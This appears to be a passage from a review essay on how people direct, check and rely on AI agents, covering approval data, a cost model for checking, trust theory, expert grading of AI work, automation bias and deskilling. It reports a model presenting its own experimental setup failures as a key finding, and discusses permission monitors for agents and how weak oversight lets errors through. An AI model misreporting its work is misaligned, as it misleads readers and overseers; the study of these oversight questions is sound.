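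A planned experiment should give more direct evidence about that feeling. In *Agency Over Time*, Sarraf and Iden (2026) plan to have people use an AI writing assistant for a consulting task over four weeks. They will vary whether the person or the system starts each interaction and how far the person can steer it. They have no results yet. Because they plan to measure people's *sense* of agency, they will still need to ask separately who determined the content.

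### Approvals, interruptions and plans

The best data on how people direct agents in practice come from Claude Code. The data mostly concern programming, and Anthropic both collected them and sells the product. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

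On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four rounds, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt. It took about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. On the two questions in the consultants' study, the average user resembles a cyborg, who decides what to do and leaves most decisions about how to do it to the AI.

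These percentages give every decision the same weight, although choosing what counts as finished usually matters more than choosing a file. They also include only decisions that left a trace in the session. If the bakery owner's agent never considered the old shop's customers, the percentages would include no decision about them, and her share would look larger than it was.

In earlier figures from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user switched this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with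 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking every step as they gain experience and intervene when something goes wrong. That is reasonable, though people who stay with a tool for 750 sessions may have been different from the start.

Only 5% of user interruptions changed the requirements. About a third supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Claude stopped on its own, 35% of the time it was to offer the user a choice between approaches. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Users therefore get many of their chances to shape the work when the agent offers them, and they depend on it to raise the choices that matter.

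People take some chances to approve or reject an AI's actions much more seriously than others. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most actions are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers, but the decline over a session suggests that repeated approvals make people less attentive.

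An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began making this check the default in Claude Code in place of individual approvals, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users probably lose little influence over the work as a result, because an agent has usually settled on an approach by the time it asks to run a command, and the person can only refuse. People see a plan while the approach can still be changed, which may be why they object to plans so much more often.

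The automatic check is also narrower in purpose than a person's review would be. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It might stop an agent from deleting the bakery's accounts, but it is not designed to catch a forecast in which the new shop takes no customers from the old one.

### Specification as control

People who give all their instructions beforehand may still shape the work, because a precise instruction can determine a choice the agent makes six hours later. Anthropic describes an accountant who has never used Python, but tells Claude exactly which rules a script must follow to reconcile accounts, and notices when it gets an unusual case wrong at the end of the month. Claude does nearly all the execution, while the accountant makes the choices that require accounting knowledge.

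In Anthropic's data, each prompt led to about five actions in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 12 for experts. Knowing the subject apparently lets people hand over more work with each instruction. The comparison is partly circular, however, because the AI model that rated expertise took into account how precisely users framed their instructions.

In the *Journal of Expertise*, Rousse and Scapini regard directing AI responsibly as a new form of expertise, which they call orchestration. They argue that people develop it in three stages: awakening, calibration and reimagination. They also acknowledge that people often have to supervise work they could not do themselves. Their account is an interpretation of how expertise is changing, and it does not establish whether someone can become good at directing work without ever having done it.

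Even a long specification covers only what its writer thought of. Some of the flaws Mollick found in Concord came from its design document. The bakery owner could regain the most important choices by adding two sentences to her request, telling the agent to assume that the old shop loses a tenth of its customers and to show her bank balance month by month. But she would have to know that these things matter, and she might have discovered that only by working through the figures. She might also have decided to wait a year once she saw how close she would come to running out of money, and she could not have put that in the request.

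She could instead tell the agent to list its assumptions and wait for her reply before building anything. That would give her back some of the choices at the planning stage, where people do seem willing to object. But the agent would still write the list, and if it left out the old shop's customers, she would have to notice that herself.

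## Deciding whether to accept a result without checking it

Once the bakery owner has her spreadsheet, she can act on it or have someone check it first. Checking every figure would use up much of the time she saved by delegating, but if she checks nothing, she may act on the agent's mistakes. Most people who delegate work to AI probably check only part of it, without much thought. Simple arithmetic shows when a partial check is reasonable, but it requires numbers that people rarely have.

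### When a check is worth its cost

The following illustrative model uses made-up figures. Suppose the owner also has an agent price a large catering job. Let p be the chance that the quote contains a serious error, L the loss if she acts on that error, d the chance that a check would find it, and c the cost of the check.

If she sends the quote unchecked, she loses p × L on average. If she has it checked, she spends c, and she still loses L when the quote contains an error that the check misses, which has a probability of p × (1 − d). The check therefore saves her p × d × L on average, and it pays when

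p × d × L > c

Say a serious error in the quote would cost her $5,000. Her accountant charges $200 to check the quote and would find eight in ten such errors. She could check it herself in an evening, which she values at $200, but she has never priced a job this size and would find only three in ten.

| Who checks | p | d | Average saving | Cost | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant | 0.10 | 0.8 | $400 | $200 | Yes |
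| The accountant, with a more reliable agent | 0.02 | 0.8 | $80 | $200 | No |
| The owner | 0.10 | 0.3 | $150 | $200 | No |

In the last row, the agent is just as unreliable as in the first, but the owner does better on average by not checking its work. The people who know least about a piece of work gain the least from checking it, but skipping the check doesn't make them any safer.

The stakes matter as much as the error rate. If an error in the forecast for the second shop could cost the owner the whole $90,000, the accountant's check would save her $1,440 on average, even with the more reliable agent. She could reasonably accept the quote without checking it and pay the accountant to check the forecast, even though the same agent made both.

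If Mollick is right that errors become harder to notice as results improve, the model also implies that people can let more errors through as AI improves, even if no one is careless. Suppose a new agent makes serious errors in only one quote in 20, but they are subtler and the accountant finds just four in ten. A check now saves $100 on average, less than the $200 it costs, so the owner stops paying for checks. With the old agent, she paid $200 per quote for checks and lost another $100 on average to errors the accountant missed, for a total of $300. With the new one, she loses an average of $250 per quote to errors. She is better off, but a serious error now gets through in one quote in 20, up from one in 50.

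The model's biggest omission is that the owner does not know p. If she never checks, she finds out about an error only when it does visible harm, and the loss from a quote that was too low may just look like a bad month. A handful of checks would not tell her much either. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 5%, she would need her accountant to check about 75 quotes without finding a serious error, which would cost $15,000. If she checked them herself, she would need about 200 quotes with no serious error found, and the company behind the agent would probably have replaced the AI model long before she finished.

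A check is therefore worth somewhat more than in the model, because it also provides a little evidence about the next result. Checking is also practice, so d may fall for someone who stops. The model also leaves out false alarms. In the model, whoever decides whether to check also bears the loss, but a freelancer who passes unchecked work to a client saves c, while the client may lose L.

### Trust without understanding

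The owner cannot work out p alone, so she has to rely on what other people know about the agent. People relied on one another in this way long before AI. The philosopher John Hardwig defended the practice in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), arguing that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that someone else has that evidence.

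One of Hardwig's examples was a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done the whole experiment, and some could not have explained how the others reached the final number. If knowing something requires having all the evidence oneself, none of the 99 knew what their paper had found. Hardwig preferred to say either that people can know things through other people's evidence, or that the group knows what no member does. He also argued that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because a layperson who insists on it will often do worse than one who defers to an expert. The last row of the table is a small example.

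In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from the same dependence on others and ask what would justify trusting AI agents that gather and produce knowledge. They want agents to demonstrate competence, make falsifiable claims, and behave in "epistemically virtuous" ways. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which builds such agents.

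Hardwig's argument fits AI agents less well. In his physics example, each part of the evidence is held by someone who understands it, has a reputation to lose and can answer questions. When Mollick's agents collected timetables for his map, the evidence ended up in files that perhaps no person has read. His trust in the map therefore has to rest on the process usually getting such figures right, rather than on someone else having good reasons for each figure.

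Philosophers call a view of this kind reliabilism: a belief is justified if a process that tends to produce true beliefs produced it. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied it to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), partly in reply to Humphreys. They accepted that large simulations are opaque in Humphreys's sense, but argued that scientists can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation is reliable, and that scientists can have evidence of this without following the steps. Durán and Formanek called their position computational reliabilism and named four sources of such evidence:

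- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results agree with measurements
- robustness analysis, or seeing whether a result survives changes in the model's assumptions
- the history of successes and failures with similar simulations
- the knowledge of experts in the field

The bakery owner could similarly ask the agent to price last year's largest job, whose real cost she knows, or give the same request to agents from different companies and look into any large disagreement. Either test would help her estimate p without following the agent's work. But agreement between the agents would be weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on similar material may make the same mistake.

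Any form of reliabilism faces what Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called the generality problem in a 1998 paper. Every result comes from a process that fits many descriptions. The process behind the catering quote could be described as an AI agent, a particular version of one model, or that version pricing food for 300 people in a small town. Each description may have a different error rate, and reliabilism does not specify which one counts. This is less of a problem for weather forecasters because they run much the same program every day and soon see what the weather does. An agent may approach each job in a new way, so its record on earlier jobs is weaker evidence about the next one. The agent that used one fruit fly to represent the group got the right average, so a record of correct answers would have counted that as a success.

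A second criticism is moral. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) argues that some uses of machine learning need a moral justification that reliability cannot provide, and that people have to build sound human procedures around the machine's output. If a system wrongly refuses someone's benefit claim, it helps them little to hear that the system is right about 99 claims in 100. The moral criticism hardly matters for a catering quote, where the generality problem seems more serious.

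Relying on a good record also has a practical weakness, because it gives people a reason to stop checking. Once they stop, nobody adds to the record, and it becomes less and less informative about newer models and different jobs. Marchal and colleagues warn that critical human review of agents' work could become obsolete. If that happened, people would be relying on agents whose reliability nobody was measuring any more.

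### How finished work fares under expert inspection

Some organisations do keep such records. Epoch AI, which compared models' research write-ups with their transcripts, has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

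Epoch graded the AI models' work against the standards it applies to its staff. Work by the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected each of these pieces or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The 65% may also overstate the quality of the work, because the models could have met the easier criteria and missed the most important ones.

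Some of the faults were obvious. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart with too much information. GPT-6 Astra made a much more dangerous mistake. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader of the finished report would have formed a false belief about AI, and could have caught the error only by asking how the experiment had been set up.

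In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This illustrates the generality problem, because someone who had chosen between them by their overall scores would not have known that one was much better at this work. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

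Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Having an AI check a result would bring c close to zero, but this preference may make d low for the kinds of fault that the AI would have produced itself.

The Remote Labor Index uses a different standard. AI agents are given real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. That is a rapid improvement, but Fable 5 still fell short on about 84% of the projects.

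None of these percentages can be used directly as p. A freelance project may fall short because it is ugly, and a report can miss one of Epoch's criteria without misleading anyone. Epoch also used few tasks, chose them from its own work and had its own staff judge the output. But both sets of results show that experts often find faults in finished work from the best models, which makes it hard to defend accepting such work unchecked when much depends on it.

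The results were better where the task was well defined. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Its staff had good reason to be less cautious, because the task was narrow, they had already examined the model's charts, and they knew enough about charts to recognise a bad one.

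### What people do when the AI is wrong

Epoch's staff checked the AI's work first and relaxed afterwards, but experiments suggest that many people defer to an AI whose work they have never checked. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

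In the first experiment, 359 people solved the puzzles in a laboratory. About a third had no AI. The others could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked, and could always give their own answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the correct answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. A third experiment, with 450 people online, added money and feedback for some of them. The table gives the share of puzzles people answered correctly.

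| | First experiment | Third experiment, no reward or feedback | Third experiment, reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, access to the AI raised accuracy by about 25 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. When people consulted it, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so they had only a limited ability to tell them apart.

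People with access to the chatbot also reported higher confidence, averaging 77% compared with 65% for people working alone. Those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. The third experiment asked about confidence in each answer separately, and people were about as confident when the AI had been wrong as when it had been right. People were somewhat more likely to be correct when they felt surer, but someone who relies on that feeling to decide whether to check will miss many of the errors an AI introduces.

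Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where someone deliberately gives part of a problem to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps thinking about the whole. Their data cover 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. People were more likely to follow a wrong answer if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed thinking hard.

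A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit reduced accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. Even with only 30 seconds, people with a correct chatbot did much better than people who had unlimited time but no AI, so it is easy to understand why people would want to defer.

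In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. But incentives and feedback helped people at least as much when they had no AI. People with incentives and feedback still scored about 19 points lower with a wrong AI available than without one, although the figure without AI is less certain because it comes from a single puzzle per person. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Outside a laboratory, people often lack such feedback. The bakery owner may wait two years to learn whether her forecast was right, and even then she may attribute an error to the weather.

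Shaw and Nave count every case of following a wrong answer as surrender, but they did not observe how much thought went into it. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that many people reach by themselves. Someone could have worked on the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at ten cents and taken the chatbot's agreement as confirmation. In the checking model's terms, a person who does not check looks the same here as one who checks with a low d. Accuracy fell below that of people with no AI, so some people clearly did give up correct answers they would otherwise have found. It matters how many of the rest were careless, because a reward might help someone who is not trying but will not teach anyone how to solve the puzzle. Prompts that make people think before they see the AI's answer may also work better for people who were careless.

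A more common-sense objection is that the chatbot was wrong far more often than a real one would be on such puzzles. Participants had presumably used chatbots before and found them mostly right, so their estimate of p was sensible, but the researchers had secretly made it false. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. At the rates in the first experiment, people whose AI was right half the time would get about 51% of the puzzles correct, slightly more than people without AI. If the AI were right 95% of the time, they would get about 69%. It would have to be wrong on nearly two-thirds of the puzzles before access to it lowered the average score. These estimates assume that people would behave the same way however reliable the AI was, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

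The objection holds against any claim that the experiments show how often AI makes people worse off. It is weaker against the findings about what happened when the AI was wrong. Frequent failure is also more realistic for longer work than for puzzles, since Epoch's experts would have sent back every task in both rounds. Rare errors also do not seem to be any easier for people to catch.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid in place of one's own attention and judgement. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people carry out simulated flight tasks, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. On the monitoring task, people without the aid did better than people with it. Those with the aid made errors of omission, missing events when it failed to alert them, and errors of commission, following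 its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

Shaw and Nave's puzzles tested only for errors of commission, in which people accept a wrong answer, because the chatbot always gave an answer they could reject. With commissioned work, the greater danger may be errors of omission, in which people don't notice that something is missing, such as the old shop's customers in the bakery forecast.

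Errors were also rare in Anthropic's more recent test of permission requests in Claude Code, where each session had one dangerous command. Testers refused that command far less often than Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers when those participants had money at stake and had just seen the chatbot fail. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but people who rarely see an AI fail have little reason to expect the next result to be bad.

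## How skills people already have fade with disuse

Someone who notices an AI's mistake may have to fix it or redo the work themselves. If the AI has been doing that work for a year, they will be out of practice. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse, and people worried about it long before chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described it in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over routine control and people watched for trouble.

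Bainbridge wrote that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. Something is usually wrong with the plant then, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but has had less practice than people who ran the plant by hand. Better automation fails less often, so the operator gets even less practice. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training. She also thought it odd to install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether its decisions are right.

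### Manual skill, reasoning and awareness

One of the three things Bainbridge's operators could lose is manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and keeps correcting. Operators who only watch the process gradually lose their sense of how much to adjust and when. If the readings then look strange, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they adjusted it badly.

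Operators also need knowledge to work out what might have gone wrong and what to try. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and Bainbridge argued that operators develop this kind only through use and feedback. She expected operators taught in a classroom without practical exercises to understand and remember little.

The third loss is awareness of the situation. Some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over without warning lacks that feel, however skilled they are. A programmer who wrote code by hand yesterday would have the same difficulty with a program that an agent had been building for nine hours. But awareness can return in half an hour, whereas a faded skill may take months to rebuild. If a test only switches off the AI, poor performance could come from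 either loss.

Watching the automation does little to prevent these losses. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### A simple model of fading skill

A small model with made-up rates shows how skill might depend on practice. Let K be a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and e the share of the work they still do themselves. In each period they gain a × e × (1 − K) through practice and lose b × (1 − e) × K through disuse, where a is the learning rate and b the forgetting rate. Skill settles where the gain equals the loss:

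K = a × e / (a × e + b × (1 − e))

The table uses a = 0.10, b = 0.02 and periods of one month, for someone who starts with full skill.

| Share of work still done (e) | Skill after 3 months | After 1 year | After 5 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

This person loses fairly little skill by handing over half the work, and most of the loss comes from handing over nearly all of the rest. The decline is slow. After three months the three cases are almost the same, so they would be hard to tell apart in a short study, and the person might not notice any change. Recovery is faster. Someone whose skill has fallen to 0.21 and who goes back to doing all the work reaches 0.78 within a year.

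The level at which skill settles depends only on the ratio of forgetting to learning, which is 0.2 here. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) derives the same formula for people who delegate a fixed share of their work, but most of its illustrations use a ratio of 2. At that ratio, the skill of someone who still does half the work settles at 0.33, compared with 0.83 at a ratio of 0.2. Predicting real skill loss from such a formula therefore requires measuring the ratio first.

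Huang and Vishnoi then let people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do. Delegating reduces their skill, which makes the AI better by comparison and leads them to delegate more. People now end up either with full skill and no delegation or with no skill and full delegation, and a small difference at the start can decide which. With a more capable AI, more people end up with no skill. Their results can improve at first and later become worse than if they had never used AI. This last finding depends on the assumption that people who practise without AI eventually become perfect, and so overtake it. If the AI were better than any person could become, people would still lose the skill, but the work would not suffer.

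Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, add that people need some skill to learn more, so someone who has lost nearly everything recovers extremely slowly. In their simulations, average human skill stays above 0.80 while the AI's ability is below 0.80 of an expert's, then falls to 0.16 when the AI reaches 0.90. They place the threshold at about 0.85. By their scoring, which averages four benchmarks, GPT-4 passed that threshold in March 2023, with a score of 0.86. Skills would take time to fall, so this doesn't refute the model, but a benchmark average is a poor guide to how much of their work people hand over.

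*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) presents another model, which simulates people who rely on AI to different degrees. These models are fairly elaborate but have hardly any human data behind them.

| Model | How much people delegate | What happens to skill | Human data used to fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple model above | A fixed share | Settles at one level | None |
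| Huang and Vishnoi | More when the AI does better | Ends up full or lost | None, only an invented example with four time periods |
| Park and colleagues | More when the AI is better or others delegate | Collapses past a threshold, with very slow recovery | One decline in each of four fields, and 102 national test scores |
| Di Santi and Florida | Different fixed patterns of reliance | Depends on the pattern and the assumed rate of loss | None |

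Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates for students, endoscopists, users of satellite navigation and pilots. Each rate comes from a single decline, and they acknowledge that this leaves zero degrees of freedom, so the model could not have failed to fit. The model also fits 102 maths scores well. These come from PISA, an international school test, and cover 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But the model uses the spread of the internet to represent delegation, so anything else that changed in schools as the internet spread could produce the same pattern. The scores also end in the year ChatGPT came out.

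### Airline pilots

Airline pilots who relied heavily on automation had kept their manual flying skills well but did worse at the mental side of flying, according to Park and colleagues' summary of work by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler. In a simulator, 38% failed basic tasks that required them to know what was happening to the aircraft. Pilots in this line of research flew by hand for only about 5 to 15 minutes per flight. That may be enough practice to preserve the feel of the controls, while the automation does nearly all the navigating and keeping track of the flight.

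Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% loss of skill because the pilots had mastered the tasks. But a failure rate does not measure how much skill each pilot lost. If every pilot became 5% worse and the pass mark was just below their old level, almost all would fail. Park and colleagues also spread the loss over about 240 months of flying, although their estimate uses only the end point. The pilot study gives good reason to think that different skills within one job fade at different rates, but it does not reliably show what those rates are.

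### The Polish colonoscopy study

The figure for endoscopists has received much more attention. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial called ACCEPT, and from then on used it on some days but not others.

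*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before centres introduced the AI with the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after that. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Share with at least one adenoma or cancer found |
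|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely on the AI too much.

The evidence for deskilling is observational, even though ACCEPT was a randomised trial. It comes from comparing patients who came before the AI arrived with those who came after, and randomisation did not decide which group a patient was in. The trial only randomised who had an examination with AI once the centres had it.

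The two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more people from the waiting list and did nearly twice as many examinations. These patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they did not know the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. They also had no record of how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, and busier doctors may have hurried.

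The bottom row of the table is another reason for caution. Even with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before it was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. This pattern could have arisen because the doctors had become less attentive whether or not they were using AI, or because the later patients were healthier.

Chance may also have exaggerated the decline at particular centres. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points, and rates that are unusually high by luck tend to drop when measured again. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

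Outside experts raised similar doubts. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thought that differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustments, and noted that the doctors' detection rates were low compared with the American target of 35%. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence of deskilling.

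A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% afterwards, but the gain that remained almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

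The trial showed no clear sign of deskilling, but it could not rule out a small amount. Within the margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to roughly 23% or risen to roughly 31%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage. The doctors judged polyp size by eye, whereas the Polish researchers counted adenomas, so the rates in the two studies are not directly comparable.

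Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the Polish effect may be temporary. If so, the effect looks more like a change in attention than a lost skill. Both research teams mention an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the software's marks might search less carefully on a day without them, and recover once the marks are gone for good. But the AI had made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegians even while it was on. They may have paid it little attention, in which case using it would have done little to weaken their own searching.

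Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after the software arrived. However, doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill.

In all the colonoscopy studies, the doctor still steers the camera and looks at the whole bowel, so e stays high in the simple model. People who receive finished reports or programs give up much more of the job, and these studies cannot show how quickly their skills would fade. AI researchers have done little to find out. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none about deskilling.

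### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and make it stronger, claiming that people become less able to oversee agents the more they do it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). To oversee an agent well, a person has to stay alert, keep track of what it has done, doubt its explanations and know the subject. People keep these abilities by using them, but someone who mostly approves an agent's steps has few occasions to look for evidence, compare alternatives or work through a problem.

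Mitchell and colleagues add that this could affect the AI as well. Developers often train models on signals from users, such as whether they approved the result. Tired overseers are more likely to approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, so training could favour such plans, even if no developer intended it, and make careful oversight harder still. They present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

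The evidence for the main claim mixes short-term and long-term effects. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, people refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but a night's sleep might restore their attention. Deskilling would mean that they did worse after months of overseeing, even when rested. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. We would expect people's brains to work differently when they have help, so this alone does not show that they have lost an ability.

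Much of the evidence is about people who use AI, so it cannot separate the effect of overseeing work from the effect of no longer doing it. Someone who reads an agent's code and questions it may well keep more skill than someone who accepts it unread. Oversight would then slow the decline, even if it could not stop it. An experiment could randomly assign people to do a job, oversee an agent doing it, or accept the agent's results unread, then test everyone without AI after several months. Until then, the evidence seems to better support Bainbridge's more modest claim that overseeing a job does not give people the practice they need to do it.

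Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and the person has to follow a whole plan as the agent carries it out. They also note that a growing number of users report trouble staying engaged, and argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust.

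The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, since those doctors used AI for months and did about as well afterwards. The reports from users are weak evidence, because people are often poor judges of their own abilities. But adapting requires feedback. People learned to be wary of search results by opening pages and seeing that some were bad, whereas users of agents often get no such feedback.

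### Which losses matter if the AI stays available

People have given up many skills without much regret. Few accountants, for example, now practise long division. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term skill reallocation. An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps might pay more attention to hidden parts of the bowel or to deciding which growths matter. They argue that reallocation becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

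It is hard to preserve the right abilities without knowing which ones fade, and even for pilots the evidence conflicts. Casner and Schooler found that pilots' manual skills were well preserved, but in their reply to the letter, the Polish researchers cited a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation reduces those skills. They also described the colonoscopy study as a way of generating hypotheses rather than a definitive result.

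When the AI is unavailable, somebody has to do the whole job or wait. Bainbridge thought the choice depended on how fast things go wrong and what it costs to stop. If operators can shut a plant down cheaply, it should shut down automatically. Some nuclear reactor failures develop within seconds, too fast for anyone to work out what is happening, so the response has to be automatic too. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its pilots need to stay in practice. Most commissioned work is more like the plant, because it can wait. If the bakery owner's agent is unavailable for a day, she can usually send her catering quote a day late, so it hardly matters that she has forgotten how to write spreadsheet formulas.

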